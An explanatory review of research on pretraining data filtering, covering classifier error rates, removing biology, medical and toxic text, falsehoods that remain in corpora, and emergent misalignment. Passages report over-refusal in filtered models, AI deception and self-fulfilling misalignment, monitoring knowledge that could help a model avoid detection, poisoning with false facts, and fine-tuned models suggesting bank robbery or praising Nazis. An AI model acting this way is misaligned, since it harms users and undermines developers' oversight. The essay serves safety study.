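In general, if *p* is the share of documents that are harmful, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If 4% of the documents were harmful, about 43% of the same filter's flags would be correct. If 1% were harmful, the filter would need a false-positive rate of about 0.9% for half of its flags to be correct. People could therefore reject most of a filter's flags even if it correctly left 95% of harmless documents unflagged.

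A false-positive rate of 5% is plausible. Mendu and colleagues also ran Perspective API on a public set of 522 toxic and 1,158 harmless texts, and its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. Their own prompt caught far more of the toxic texts but flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. Ordinary web pages are probably easier to classify than these test cases, so the rates on a real corpus may be lower.

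The share of harmful text is harder to estimate. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measured toxic language in ten large corpora. A classifier flagged 1% to 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus, and a word-based method flagged 0.01% to 16.6%. Such estimates include the tools' false positives. The filter in the invented example, for instance, would flag 5.85% of documents in a corpus where only 1% are harmful.

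The share of text that a filter flags in a real corpus is just as ambiguous. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a classifier from the Safety Pretraining project to score about 500 million documents for safety on a scale from 0 to 5. Documents that scored 3 or more, which the team treated as harmful, contained 5.5% of the text. That is close to the share that the invented filter flags, so we can't tell from the figure alone whether most of the flagged text was harmful.

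Newer systems can do much better than the invented filter. When *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service on harmless text chosen to be difficult, the service flagged only 1.3% of the English cases and none of the educational texts. But this result doesn't guarantee that most of the service's flags would be right.

The service made no mistakes on the 115 to 118 harmless English cases in each of three harm categories. A system with a true false-positive rate of 3.2% would still have about a one-in-forty chance of making no mistakes on 115 cases. The researchers calculate that only one flag in five would be correct at that rate. A test would need about 400 harmless cases in each category, with no mistakes, to rule out a rate above 0.9% with the same confidence.

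### What filters miss

Filters that flag too much harmless text still let harmful text through. The commercial service missed about one harmful English case in nine, and *SITO* warns that its real recall may be lower because the test used synthetic text. Perspective API missed about half of the toxic pages in the test by Mendu and colleagues. They also found toxic material on 2.1% of C4's pages after blocklist filtering.

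*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* also tested the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that had passed all four filters. Each guardrail flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe, or 1.5% to 4.2%. Some flags were for harms that the filters don't look for. More than two-thirds of Llama-Guard's flags, for example, were for intellectual property or privacy. But MD-Judge flagged 2,948 sentences for toxicity or for how they represent people, which three of the four filters do try to detect.

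These counts probably overstate how much harmful text the filters miss, because the annotators would have kept most of what guardrails flag. But the annotators also found harm in some sentences that every filter had passed, including an advertisement for cannabis sweets.

Word lists are also easy to evade. The native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues judged 28.9% of the African American Language texts left in C4 inappropriate for a model to generate, though their agreement was low (kappa of 0.188), so the percentage is uncertain. Many of the texts got past the blocklist because they contain listed words with asterisks or altered spellings. The blocklist keeps a page that spells a swear word "fuk", even though it deletes a sex education page for using the word "sex".

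## What does a model lose when accurate but flagged text is removed?

When a harmlessness filter deletes an accurate page, the model loses whatever it would have learned from that page. Sometimes this is the purpose, as when a developer removes papers on dangerous viruses to keep their contents out of the model. But a developer who removes racist abuse mainly wants the model not to write abuse, and may still want it to recognize abuse in other people's writing. Experiments on dangerous knowledge and on offensive text have had different results.

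### Keeping dangerous biology out of a model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests whether filtering training data can keep dual-use biology out of a model. The team trained a set of models with 6.9 billion parameters, one on unfiltered text and the others on text without documents related to biological threats. As a stand-in for truly dangerous material, they used published biology that is close to it but fairly harmless in itself. They measured the models' knowledge of this biology with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by experts.

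Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 papers on the target topics. The team kept only terms that appeared often enough in those papers compared with general biology papers. A document fails if it contains at least two of the terms. A trained classifier can then check the failed documents and pass those it rates as unrelated to the target topics.

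The blocklist did most of the filtering for the main models. It was the only filter for pretraining on 500 billion tokens, where it removed 8.42% of the documents. Training ended with another 50 billion tokens that were richer in science. For this final stage, one model's data was again filtered with only the blocklist, which removed 9.36% of the documents. Adding the classifier for another model lowered the figure to 4.96%.

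Most of the documents that the blocklist removed were probably harmless. Its terms include "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics", so it would flag a health agency's page about an inactivated vaccine against coronaviruses. On a test set that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of its flags were correct. For an additional model, the team removed a document from the pretraining corpus only if the blocklist flagged it and the classifier scored it at least 0.5. This removed 0.94% of the documents. If the classifier was roughly right, almost nine in ten of the documents that the blocklist alone removed were outside the target.

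The filtered models still knew much less about the target topics:

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in the final stretch | Threat-related questions, options shown | Threat-related questions, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
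| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Each threat-related question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The filtered models scored at about that level when they rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, a format that makes it harder to guess well. When they saw all four options, they scored well above chance, even though the team had dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

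The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The model filtered only with the blocklist lost half a point, mainly because its MMLU score fell from 44.9% to 43.2%. The model with the classifier in the final stretch gained almost two points, nearly all from a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where its score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. Removing virology papers is unlikely to have caused that improvement. If one score can move by seven points for unrelated reasons, an average loss of half a point is too small to mean much.

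These tests could miss some losses, however. To test knowledge of harmless biology, the team used MMLU's high school and college biology questions but left out two other biology subjects, including virology, because they overlap with WMDP-Bio. A model that had lost ordinary facts about vaccines or common infections could therefore show no loss on these tests. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks don't capture.

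The benefit of this loss is that the removed knowledge is hard to restore, which matters most when anyone can download a model and train it further. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those safeguards. Adding deliberately false biology documents brought no clear extra benefit.

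But the filtered models lost only the facts, which they could still use when someone supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 difficult questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered and unfiltered models both answered well. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore find what its developer had removed. The team points out that a company hosting a model could also give trusted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge and withhold it from everyone else.

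### Three ways to remove medicine

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove all medical knowledge from their models while preserving biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, and because medicine is a large subject with plenty of existing tests. The choice also makes the experiment a good test of what happens to a model trained without a large body of mostly accurate, useful text.

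They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. Symptoms, treatments, virology and neurology counted as medicine, whereas psychiatry, public health and pregnancy did not. They compared three methods, which would treat this sentence from a travel diary differently:

*The ferry was late, the nurse gave my father aspirin for his fever, and we played cards until dark.*

Suppose a classifier marks the words "gave my father aspirin for his fever" as medical.

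- **Document removal** judges the page as a whole. A travel diary is not a medical page, so all of it stays, including the aspirin. A page about aspirin goes, along with any sentences in it about other things.
- **Loss masking** keeps every word on the page, but the marked words don't count when training adjusts the model. The model gets no practice at predicting "aspirin", although it still reads the word while learning to predict "and we played cards".
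- **Token removal** puts a placeholder where each marked token stood and also leaves those positions out of the training score. The model never sees "aspirin", but it has to learn from a sentence with a hole in it.

In ordinary pretraining, the model learns by reducing its loss, which is a measure of how badly it predicts each token. Both token-level methods change the loss to:

loss = −Σₜ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

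Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *p* is the model's probability for that token given the earlier tokens. The factor *m*ₜ is 0 for marked tokens and 1 for all others, so marked tokens add nothing to the loss. The earlier tokens are the original ones in loss masking but include the placeholders in token removal.

Medical knowledge is spread thinly over the web, which gives token-level methods an advantage. About 77% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu contained at least one medical token. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical, so removing documents deletes about as much non-medical text as medical text and leaves many short medical passages in place. Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of the filters and found that, for the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens harmed the model's ability in biology less than filtering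 documents did.

The researchers express the effect as a compute slowdown. They measured how well a filtered model predicted medical papers, then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. For the largest models, this was about one-thirtieth of the filtered model's compute with document removal and less than one seven-thousandth with token removal. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

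The 7,000-fold figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. If training text grew in proportion to model size, as is usual in this kind of training, the largest model used roughly 900 times as much compute as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown would then correspond to an unfiltered model smaller than any trained for the comparison, so the estimate depends on the trend continuing below that size.

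The filtered models, including those trained with document removal, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects hardly changed, though the token-level methods slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to what they removed.

### Fluent answers without the facts

Removing medical text from the training data did not make the models say that they lacked medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to chat and asked them health questions that people commonly search for online. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, judged the answers. With token-level filtering, the answers were about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's according to the paper's main text, or up to twenty times according to a figure caption.

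Some answers were repetitive nonsense, but others were fluent and wrong. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named the bacterium and contaminated food. The model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the one trained with token removal described cell division. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models treated "cold" as a temperature and gave thresholds in degrees.

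The model trained with document removal did better on average, but some of its mistakes would be harder for a reader to spot. Partial removal can leave a model with enough medical vocabulary to sound right. This model attributed botulism to bacteria such as Salmonella and advised against raw meat and eggs. It also described diabetic retinopathy, a common eye disease, as a rare disorder of the pancreas that affects one person in 1,000. Many more people might believe the advice about raw eggs than would believe that peer pressure causes botulism.

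Removing accurate but flagged text can therefore produce a model that gives false answers that a harmlessness filter would pass, because they contain no insults, threats or dangerous instructions. The models were small, and the published examples cover only five randomly chosen questions, so a current commercial model might behave differently. Its developer could also train it to abstain, as Reflection does for factual questions, but that would be a separate step because deleting the text only removes knowledge.

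### Teaching the filtered model to refuse

A developer who has removed a subject from the training data may still want the model to decline questions about it. Filtering might make this harder, since the model has seen little of the subject it needs to recognize. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions in a single sentence but still answer ordinary requests. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds and repeated the training three times.

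The results depended on how they had filtered the pretraining data:

| Method | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | None to speak of |
| Document removal | Only slightly more frequent than refusals of ordinary requests | Frequent |

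The over-refusal after document removal is the most worrying result for a curator, because deleting whole documents is the standard way to filter. But it may depend on training details. In a second version of the experiment, where the models learned to refuse with a single token instead of a sentence, the model trained with document removal refused few ordinary requests. Token removal still led to many more correct refusals than no filtering.

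Rathi and Radford suggest that token removal makes the task easier because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A model that has never seen "aspirin" can treat the unfamiliar word as a cue to refuse. Two further tests fit this explanation. Probes trained on the models' internal activity showed that the filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model. But small models trained with token-level filtering were much worse at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers, as expected if all medical text was unfamiliar to them in much the same way.

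This limits how precisely a developer can control the model. The model can learn to refuse medicine as a whole, but it would probably struggle to answer questions about strokes while refusing questions about viruses. Dual-use knowledge requires that kind of distinction, since a developer rarely wants a model to refuse an entire science. The refusals in this experiment also served as abstention, because the model was declining questions it couldn't have answered correctly anyway.

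### Removing offensive text

Offensive text raises a different problem, because a model can need it to recognize offense. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) documented this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, using models with 1.5 billion parameters. The team trained some of the models on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective API had given high toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team also tried the original C4 blocklist and an inverse filter that removes the least toxic documents.

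They then measured how often the models produced toxic text and, after fine-tuning them for each task, how well they recognized toxicity and answered questions. The changes below are relative to a model trained on the unfiltered corpus:

| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92.2% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
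| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Any word on the blocklist | 78.6% | −25.6 | −1.8 | – |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but made the model worse at recognizing toxicity, even after fine-tuning on labeled examples. Moderate filters balanced the two better. Removing documents that scored above 0.7 cut toxic output by about a quarter and lowered recognition by only 1.6%. The blocklist cut toxic output by a similar amount but removed 50% more text.

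The losses in question answering are more relevant to accurate text, because most of the questions had nothing to do with toxicity. As Longpre and colleagues note, the filtered models may have done worse partly because they had less text to learn from. But the inverse filter removed more text than the 0.9 threshold did, and question answering improved. The kind of text removed must therefore matter as well as the amount.

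In both corpora the study examined, documents with high toxicity scores were several times longer than average and scored higher for writing quality than documents with low toxicity scores. Books had more profane and sexual content than other sources but were also among the best written. A toxicity filter may therefore remove entire novels, memoirs and histories because of a few violent or sexual passages.

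The results probably overstate how well the filters work, because Perspective API both selected the documents to delete and scored most of the models' output. The models therefore had less opportunity to learn the kind of toxicity that this tool detects. Mendu and colleagues found that the tool also misses many toxic pages, so subtler toxicity could have declined less than the table suggests.

### Adding offensive text on purpose

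If a model needs some offensive text to recognize offense, adding more might make the model easier to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* with Olmo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and varied the share of training data that came from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, from 0% to 25%. They trained each version twice.

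Before any correction, models trained on more 4chan data generally produced more toxic output. The team then tried to make them less toxic by adding an instruction to the prompt, fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and using DPO, the preference training method. They also tried steering, which shifts some of the numbers inside the model as it writes. A probe first finds the direction in which those numbers differ between toxic and harmless text, and steering then shifts them toward the harmless side.

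The table compares the model trained without 4chan ("clean") with the one trained on 10% 4chan. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. Prediction loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so it shows how much general ability the model lost through the correction.

| Correction | Toxigen prompts: clean | Toxigen prompts: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Prediction loss: clean | Prediction loss: 10% 4chan |
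|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

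After every type of correction, the model trained on data that included 4chan was less toxic than the model trained without it, although it had started out more toxic. The difference was small for fine-tuning on good answers and large for DPO. Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity but raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the model typically gave the correct next token only a little over half the probability it gave before.

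The fairest comparison is between settings with similar prediction loss. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic on both sets of prompts than the clean model with medium steering, and its prediction loss was lower. So the benefit doesn't come only from steering the 4chan model more strongly.

Li and colleagues explain the benefit through what they call entanglement. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions to put them in, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If toxicity overlaps with, say, informal speech, pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from informal speech. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

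*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over all *j* ≠ *i*

Each *v* is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. When there are more concepts (*N*) than dimensions (*M*), some overlap is unavoidable, and the most entangled concept has an entanglement of at least √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)). For the 12 concepts and 4 dimensions of the team's toy model, this minimum is 0.43.

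In the toy model, one group of concepts that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and its entanglement fell toward the average as the team added examples. Toxicity might be similarly entangled in a carefully filtered corpus, in which case adding 4chan text would give it a clearer direction of its own.

The evidence from the real models is weaker. The team didn't measure entanglement in them directly. Instead, they trained probes on individual parts of each model. The probes were better at recognizing toxic text in the model whose training data was 25% 4chan, by about one percentage point on average. A few parts improved more, and steering acts on the parts where the probes recognize toxic text best.

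The team also gave the strongly steered models 200 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model with 10% 4chan data produced such answers to 38.5% of them, compared with 46% for the clean model. This difference of 15 prompts could plausibly be due to chance.

These results don't show that a developer should add abuse to a training corpus. Toxicity after steering was lowest at 10% 4chan and rose at higher shares, and Li and colleagues say that others would have to experiment to find the best share for their own models. 4chan posts are also a poor example of text that is true but flagged, since they can be both abusive and false. The study is indirectly relevant to accurate text, because if a model benefits from seeing abuse, a curator has less reason to delete a court record or a history book for quoting it.

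### Do knowledge and tendencies respond differently?

The results seem to conflict. Removing biology or medical text reliably left models ignorant of the subject, and removing it at the token level also made refusal easier to teach. Removing offensive text reduced toxic output but made models worse at recognizing toxicity and, in the experiment by Li and colleagues, harder to correct.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a speculative explanation that distinguishes precise knowledge, such as a scientific fact, from a tendency, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests. A precise fact appears in a small share of documents, and a model that never sees those documents can't easily work it out from the rest. A tendency requires no particular fact, so a model can pick up the words and habits behind an insult from almost any large collection of text. If they are right, filtering can give lasting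 protection against unwanted knowledge but not against unwanted tendencies, and a model may need to have seen bad behavior to avoid it.

A small test compared two models with 1.7 billion parameters from the *Safety Pretraining* project, one of which was trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. After further training on harmful examples, the filtered model kept its safe behavior only slightly better than the unfiltered one. It was also more likely than the unfiltered model to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained examples of compliance. These results fit the hypothesis, but the test covered only one pair of small models.

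Rathi and Radford offer a compatible explanation for why recognition differs. After token removal, a model can spot medical text by noticing unfamiliar words. Toxicity is harder to spot because a toxic sentence can consist entirely of familiar words in a hurtful combination. A filter that deletes such sentences leaves all of their words elsewhere in the corpus.

The strictest filter used by Longpre and colleagues halved toxic output, so filtering can weaken a tendency. The hypothesis can therefore only be about whether the change lasts under later training or hostile prompts, which their study didn't test. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why removing documents caused over-refusal in one version of the medical experiment while removing tokens did not, even though both methods removed the same kind of knowledge.

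The studies removed different kinds of text, but they also differed in model size, corpus, filter and tests. A better comparison would train two otherwise identical models, one on data without a body of facts and the other on data without a style of writing, then give both the same later training and tests. Until someone does that, the distinction is a reasonable guess that agrees with most of the results.

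The distinction is also hard to apply to real documents, which often contain both. An accurate history of lynching contains facts about who died and why, and it may quote the killers' language. A filter that targets the language also deletes the facts, which may partly explain why models trained on text filtered for toxicity were worse at answering ordinary questions.

### Accurate writing about AI misbehavior

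Some accurate text may be risky because of what it teaches a model about itself. A news report about a chatbot that deceived its testers can be true without encouraging readers to deceive anyone. But a model trained on many such reports might learn to associate AI systems with deception and become deceptive itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that conflicts with what its developers intended.

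In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them. The large improvement came from adding text, so it doesn't show that deleting accurate reports of misbehavior would help as much.

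A developer might have another reason to delete some of this writing. Rathi and Radford mention text about how developers test and monitor their models, which could help a model avoid detection. They expect filtering to work here as it did for medicine, but they haven't tested it. If the hypothesis about knowledge and tendencies is right, filtering should work better on the details of a particular monitoring method than on the general idea that AI systems deceive people, which also appears in novels, films and everyday conversation. But a model that knows little about how AI systems fail would be less useful to the people trying to prevent those failures.

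## What happens when harmless falsehoods stay in the training data?

Unlike true text that gets flagged, safe but false text usually stays in the training data, so the model may repeat its false claims. In experiments, the effect has sometimes been smaller than this and sometimes much worse, depending on whether the errors follow a pattern and whether the model has already learned the correct information.

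### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Training data from the web often contains both a true and a false version of the same claim. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, reproduced this in a small, controlled experiment. A program generated 5,000 mathematics problems, and each appeared in the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The mistakes were random in one corpus, while in another all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

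The usual way to find out which side a model favors is to compare the correct answer with one wrong answer. Krestnikov warns that this comparison is biased. Suppose the wrong answer to a problem can take ten forms, and the model can't predict which one will appear. If it simply copies the frequencies in its training data, it gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The correct answer then beats any single wrong answer by ten to one, although the model has no preference for the truth. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with every wrong solution the program could have written:

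share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σᵢ *P*(falseᵢ))

A model that copies frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a 59.0% share against random errors. When Krestnikov compared it with only the one error in the corpus, its share was 77.6%, and it won 87.4% of simple head-to-head comparisons. These two usual tests therefore overstated the model's preference for the truth by a factor of three or four. Smaller models showed no preference on this corpus, but the measure is less reliable for them because they assign some probability to solutions that never appeared in training.

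The correct solution had no advantage over the consistent false rule at any size, with a share of 46.7% to 49.3% when the solutions were of equal length. In larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and about 50% against a single false rule. The share fell to between 43% and 45% when one visible digit in the problem determined which error appeared, so that the model could learn to predict the error.

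In a separate experiment, which is an exception to this pattern, the model favored the truth over a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution. Krestnikov has no explanation for this result. Krestnikov also withdrew an earlier claim that a model discards unrelated mistakes but keeps a false rule because one rule takes less space to store than thousands of mistakes. Two experiments designed to test this claim turned out to measure the bias in the usual comparison instead.

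These are small models trained mostly on artificial mathematics, but the result for consistent errors also held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov changed the names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favored the original in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. The myth that astronauts can see the Great Wall from the Moon resembles this kind of error, because every page that repeats it makes the same mistake. Models can also favor an error when it is more common than the truth. In the mathematics experiments, when 80% of the solutions followed the false rule, models favored it in 90% of comparisons.

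### From a false answer to a false decision

A model that gives a false answer may not act on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight open models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each targeted country. The statements contained no code phrase to set off the bad behavior later, unlike the data in many poisoning studies. Tian and Rizoiu also trained a control version of each model on the same number of statements with the true capital.

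When Tian and Rizoiu tested the models directly, the false capital scored higher than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. They then had the models play Guess the Capital, a game with a board of eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model doesn't see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether France's capital is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers, so only the model's answers can change the pick.

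Training on the falsehood raised the share of games that ended with the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, favored the false capital in 99.6% of direct tests, but the share of its games that ended with that capital rose from 0.3% to 2.7%.

The design of the game explains some of this gap. Four of the seven questions have different answers for the true capital and the false one. The false capital needs three of those answers, or two and a tie-break, to beat the true one, so an occasional false answer doesn't change the result. But the gap also appears in the individual answers. On those four questions, the smallest model's answers matched the false capital 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for its truthfully trained versions.

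Accuracy also fell by more than the small shift toward the false capital suggests, because a mixture of answers based on both capitals can point to a third city. The share of games that ended with the true capital fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points. For Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, although the model picked the false capital only 10.3 points more often.

A correct direct answer doesn't guarantee that a fact is undamaged either. In a version with half as many false statements, the smallest model still favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly, but those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 games in which its pick switched from the true capital to the false one.

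Correcting the facts does not always repair the decisions either. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false capitals instead of true ones, then trained it on the true ones. It favored the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct tests but won only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than picking a card at random. A control model with the same corrective training won 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared beside the true ones, which is closer to what happens on the web, the model won 82.7% of games after correction.

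### A story that outlasts its number

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over fires, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers trained a model on text in which the posts made up less than 2%, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Of its 36 answers, 15 presented arson arrests as fact, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the original figure of 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half.

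The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts taught the false story. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but called the charges "arrests for arson" led to the false claim in 7 of 12 answers. The same wording with the number 183 did so in 8 of 12. Accurate wording never led to the false claim, even with the wrong number. An accuracy filter that checked only the number would pass the passages that combine the correct number with the false wording, although they teach the false story almost as well as the original posts.

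Late in training, the model had nearly stopped giving the false figure of 183 when asked how many people police had charged, but its replies were still too high. The researchers checked each reply against thresholds of 50 and 100, as someone using the figure for a decision might. The true count is below both, but 86 of the 96 checks gave the wrong result. Models trained on neutral text also did badly, with 68 wrong results, so the posts caused only part of this error.

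### When wrong answers lead to broad misconduct

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can also cause broad misconduct on subjects that the training never mentioned, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which a model trained to write insecure code praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

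Insecure code is harmful in itself, so that case doesn't show whether harmless errors would have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects. These included mathematics and science as well as subjects where errors can easily do harm, such as health and law. Wrong answers in every subject made the model misaligned, while correct answers did not. For instance, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

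The team looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into individual features. The most important feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

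Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give wrong answers, so training on wrong answers makes the model act more like that character in other ways too.

### Five levels of wrongness

If this explanation is right, the wrong answers wouldn't need to be harmful, only ones that an honest assistant wouldn't give. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowingly Wrong* with false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports.

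The researchers first asked a model to write incorrect answers, then had it rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. A second model rated every version for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. They removed the instructions that had produced the errors, so the training data consisted of ordinary questions with confident wrong answers. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on each level.

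One trivia question asks where to go to see the Eiffel Tower. The researchers give these examples, which a smaller Qwen model wrote:

| Level | Where the answer places the Eiffel Tower |
|---|---|
| 1 | Madrid |
| 3 | London |
| 5 | "floating in the Gulf of Mexico" |

None of these contain anything a harmlessness filter should flag. London is no more false than Madrid, so the levels partly reflect how absurd the rating model judged an answer to be. The levels are similarly rough in the mathematics examples. For a problem whose correct answer is 108, the sample answers are 110 at level 1, 324 at level 3 and 240 at level 5, so the level 5 answer is closer to correct than the level 3 answer. The rating also covered the reasoning, which had more mistakes at level 5.

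The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models unrelated questions designed to reveal misconduct. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had assigned a lower probability to the kind of wrong answer used in fine-tuning. The correlation was above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another, from the UK's AI Security Institute. Scores on general knowledge barely changed, so the misconduct didn't come from fine-tuning breaking the models.

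When the fine-tuned models answered new questions freely, their answers were about as wrong as the ones they had trained on. But they hadn't simply forgotten the truth, because they still gave the true answer the highest probability when they had to choose from a list that included it. Asked where the Eiffel Tower is, such a model would write something absurd but still favor Paris on a multiple-choice test. The researchers' probe of the models' beliefs was also worse at distinguishing the trained kind of error from the truth.

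Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement between the measures "internal inconsistency" and suggest that it causes the misalignment. But the training data contained only free-form answers, so a simpler possible explanation for the multiple-choice results is that the models changed their behavior only when answering freely.

Wang and colleagues' experiments seem to show the opposite. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This may be because they graded absurd answers as incoherent instead of misaligned, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them. Their data also included advice that could hurt someone, and a subtle error in medical advice may be worse than an obvious one. They didn't measure how strongly the model disbelieved each set, so a direct comparison is impossible. A curator can't safely assume that mild errors are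 harmless.

### One false fact, taught in two ways

Developers update models with new facts, though they wouldn't fine-tune a commercial model to place the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico. In training, a new fact that contradicts what a model learned earlier is much like a false one. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with single facts. They chose 12 that the original model clearly treated as true and trained it on the opposite of each.

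One of the false facts was that Remain won the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum and the country never left the European Union. The researchers produced two sets of training answers for it:

- **Instructed-false:** they told a model to answer questions about the subject incorrectly, always on the basis of the false claim, and never to admit that it was false.
- **Immersive-false:** they described a world in which Remain had won, including what followed from it, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

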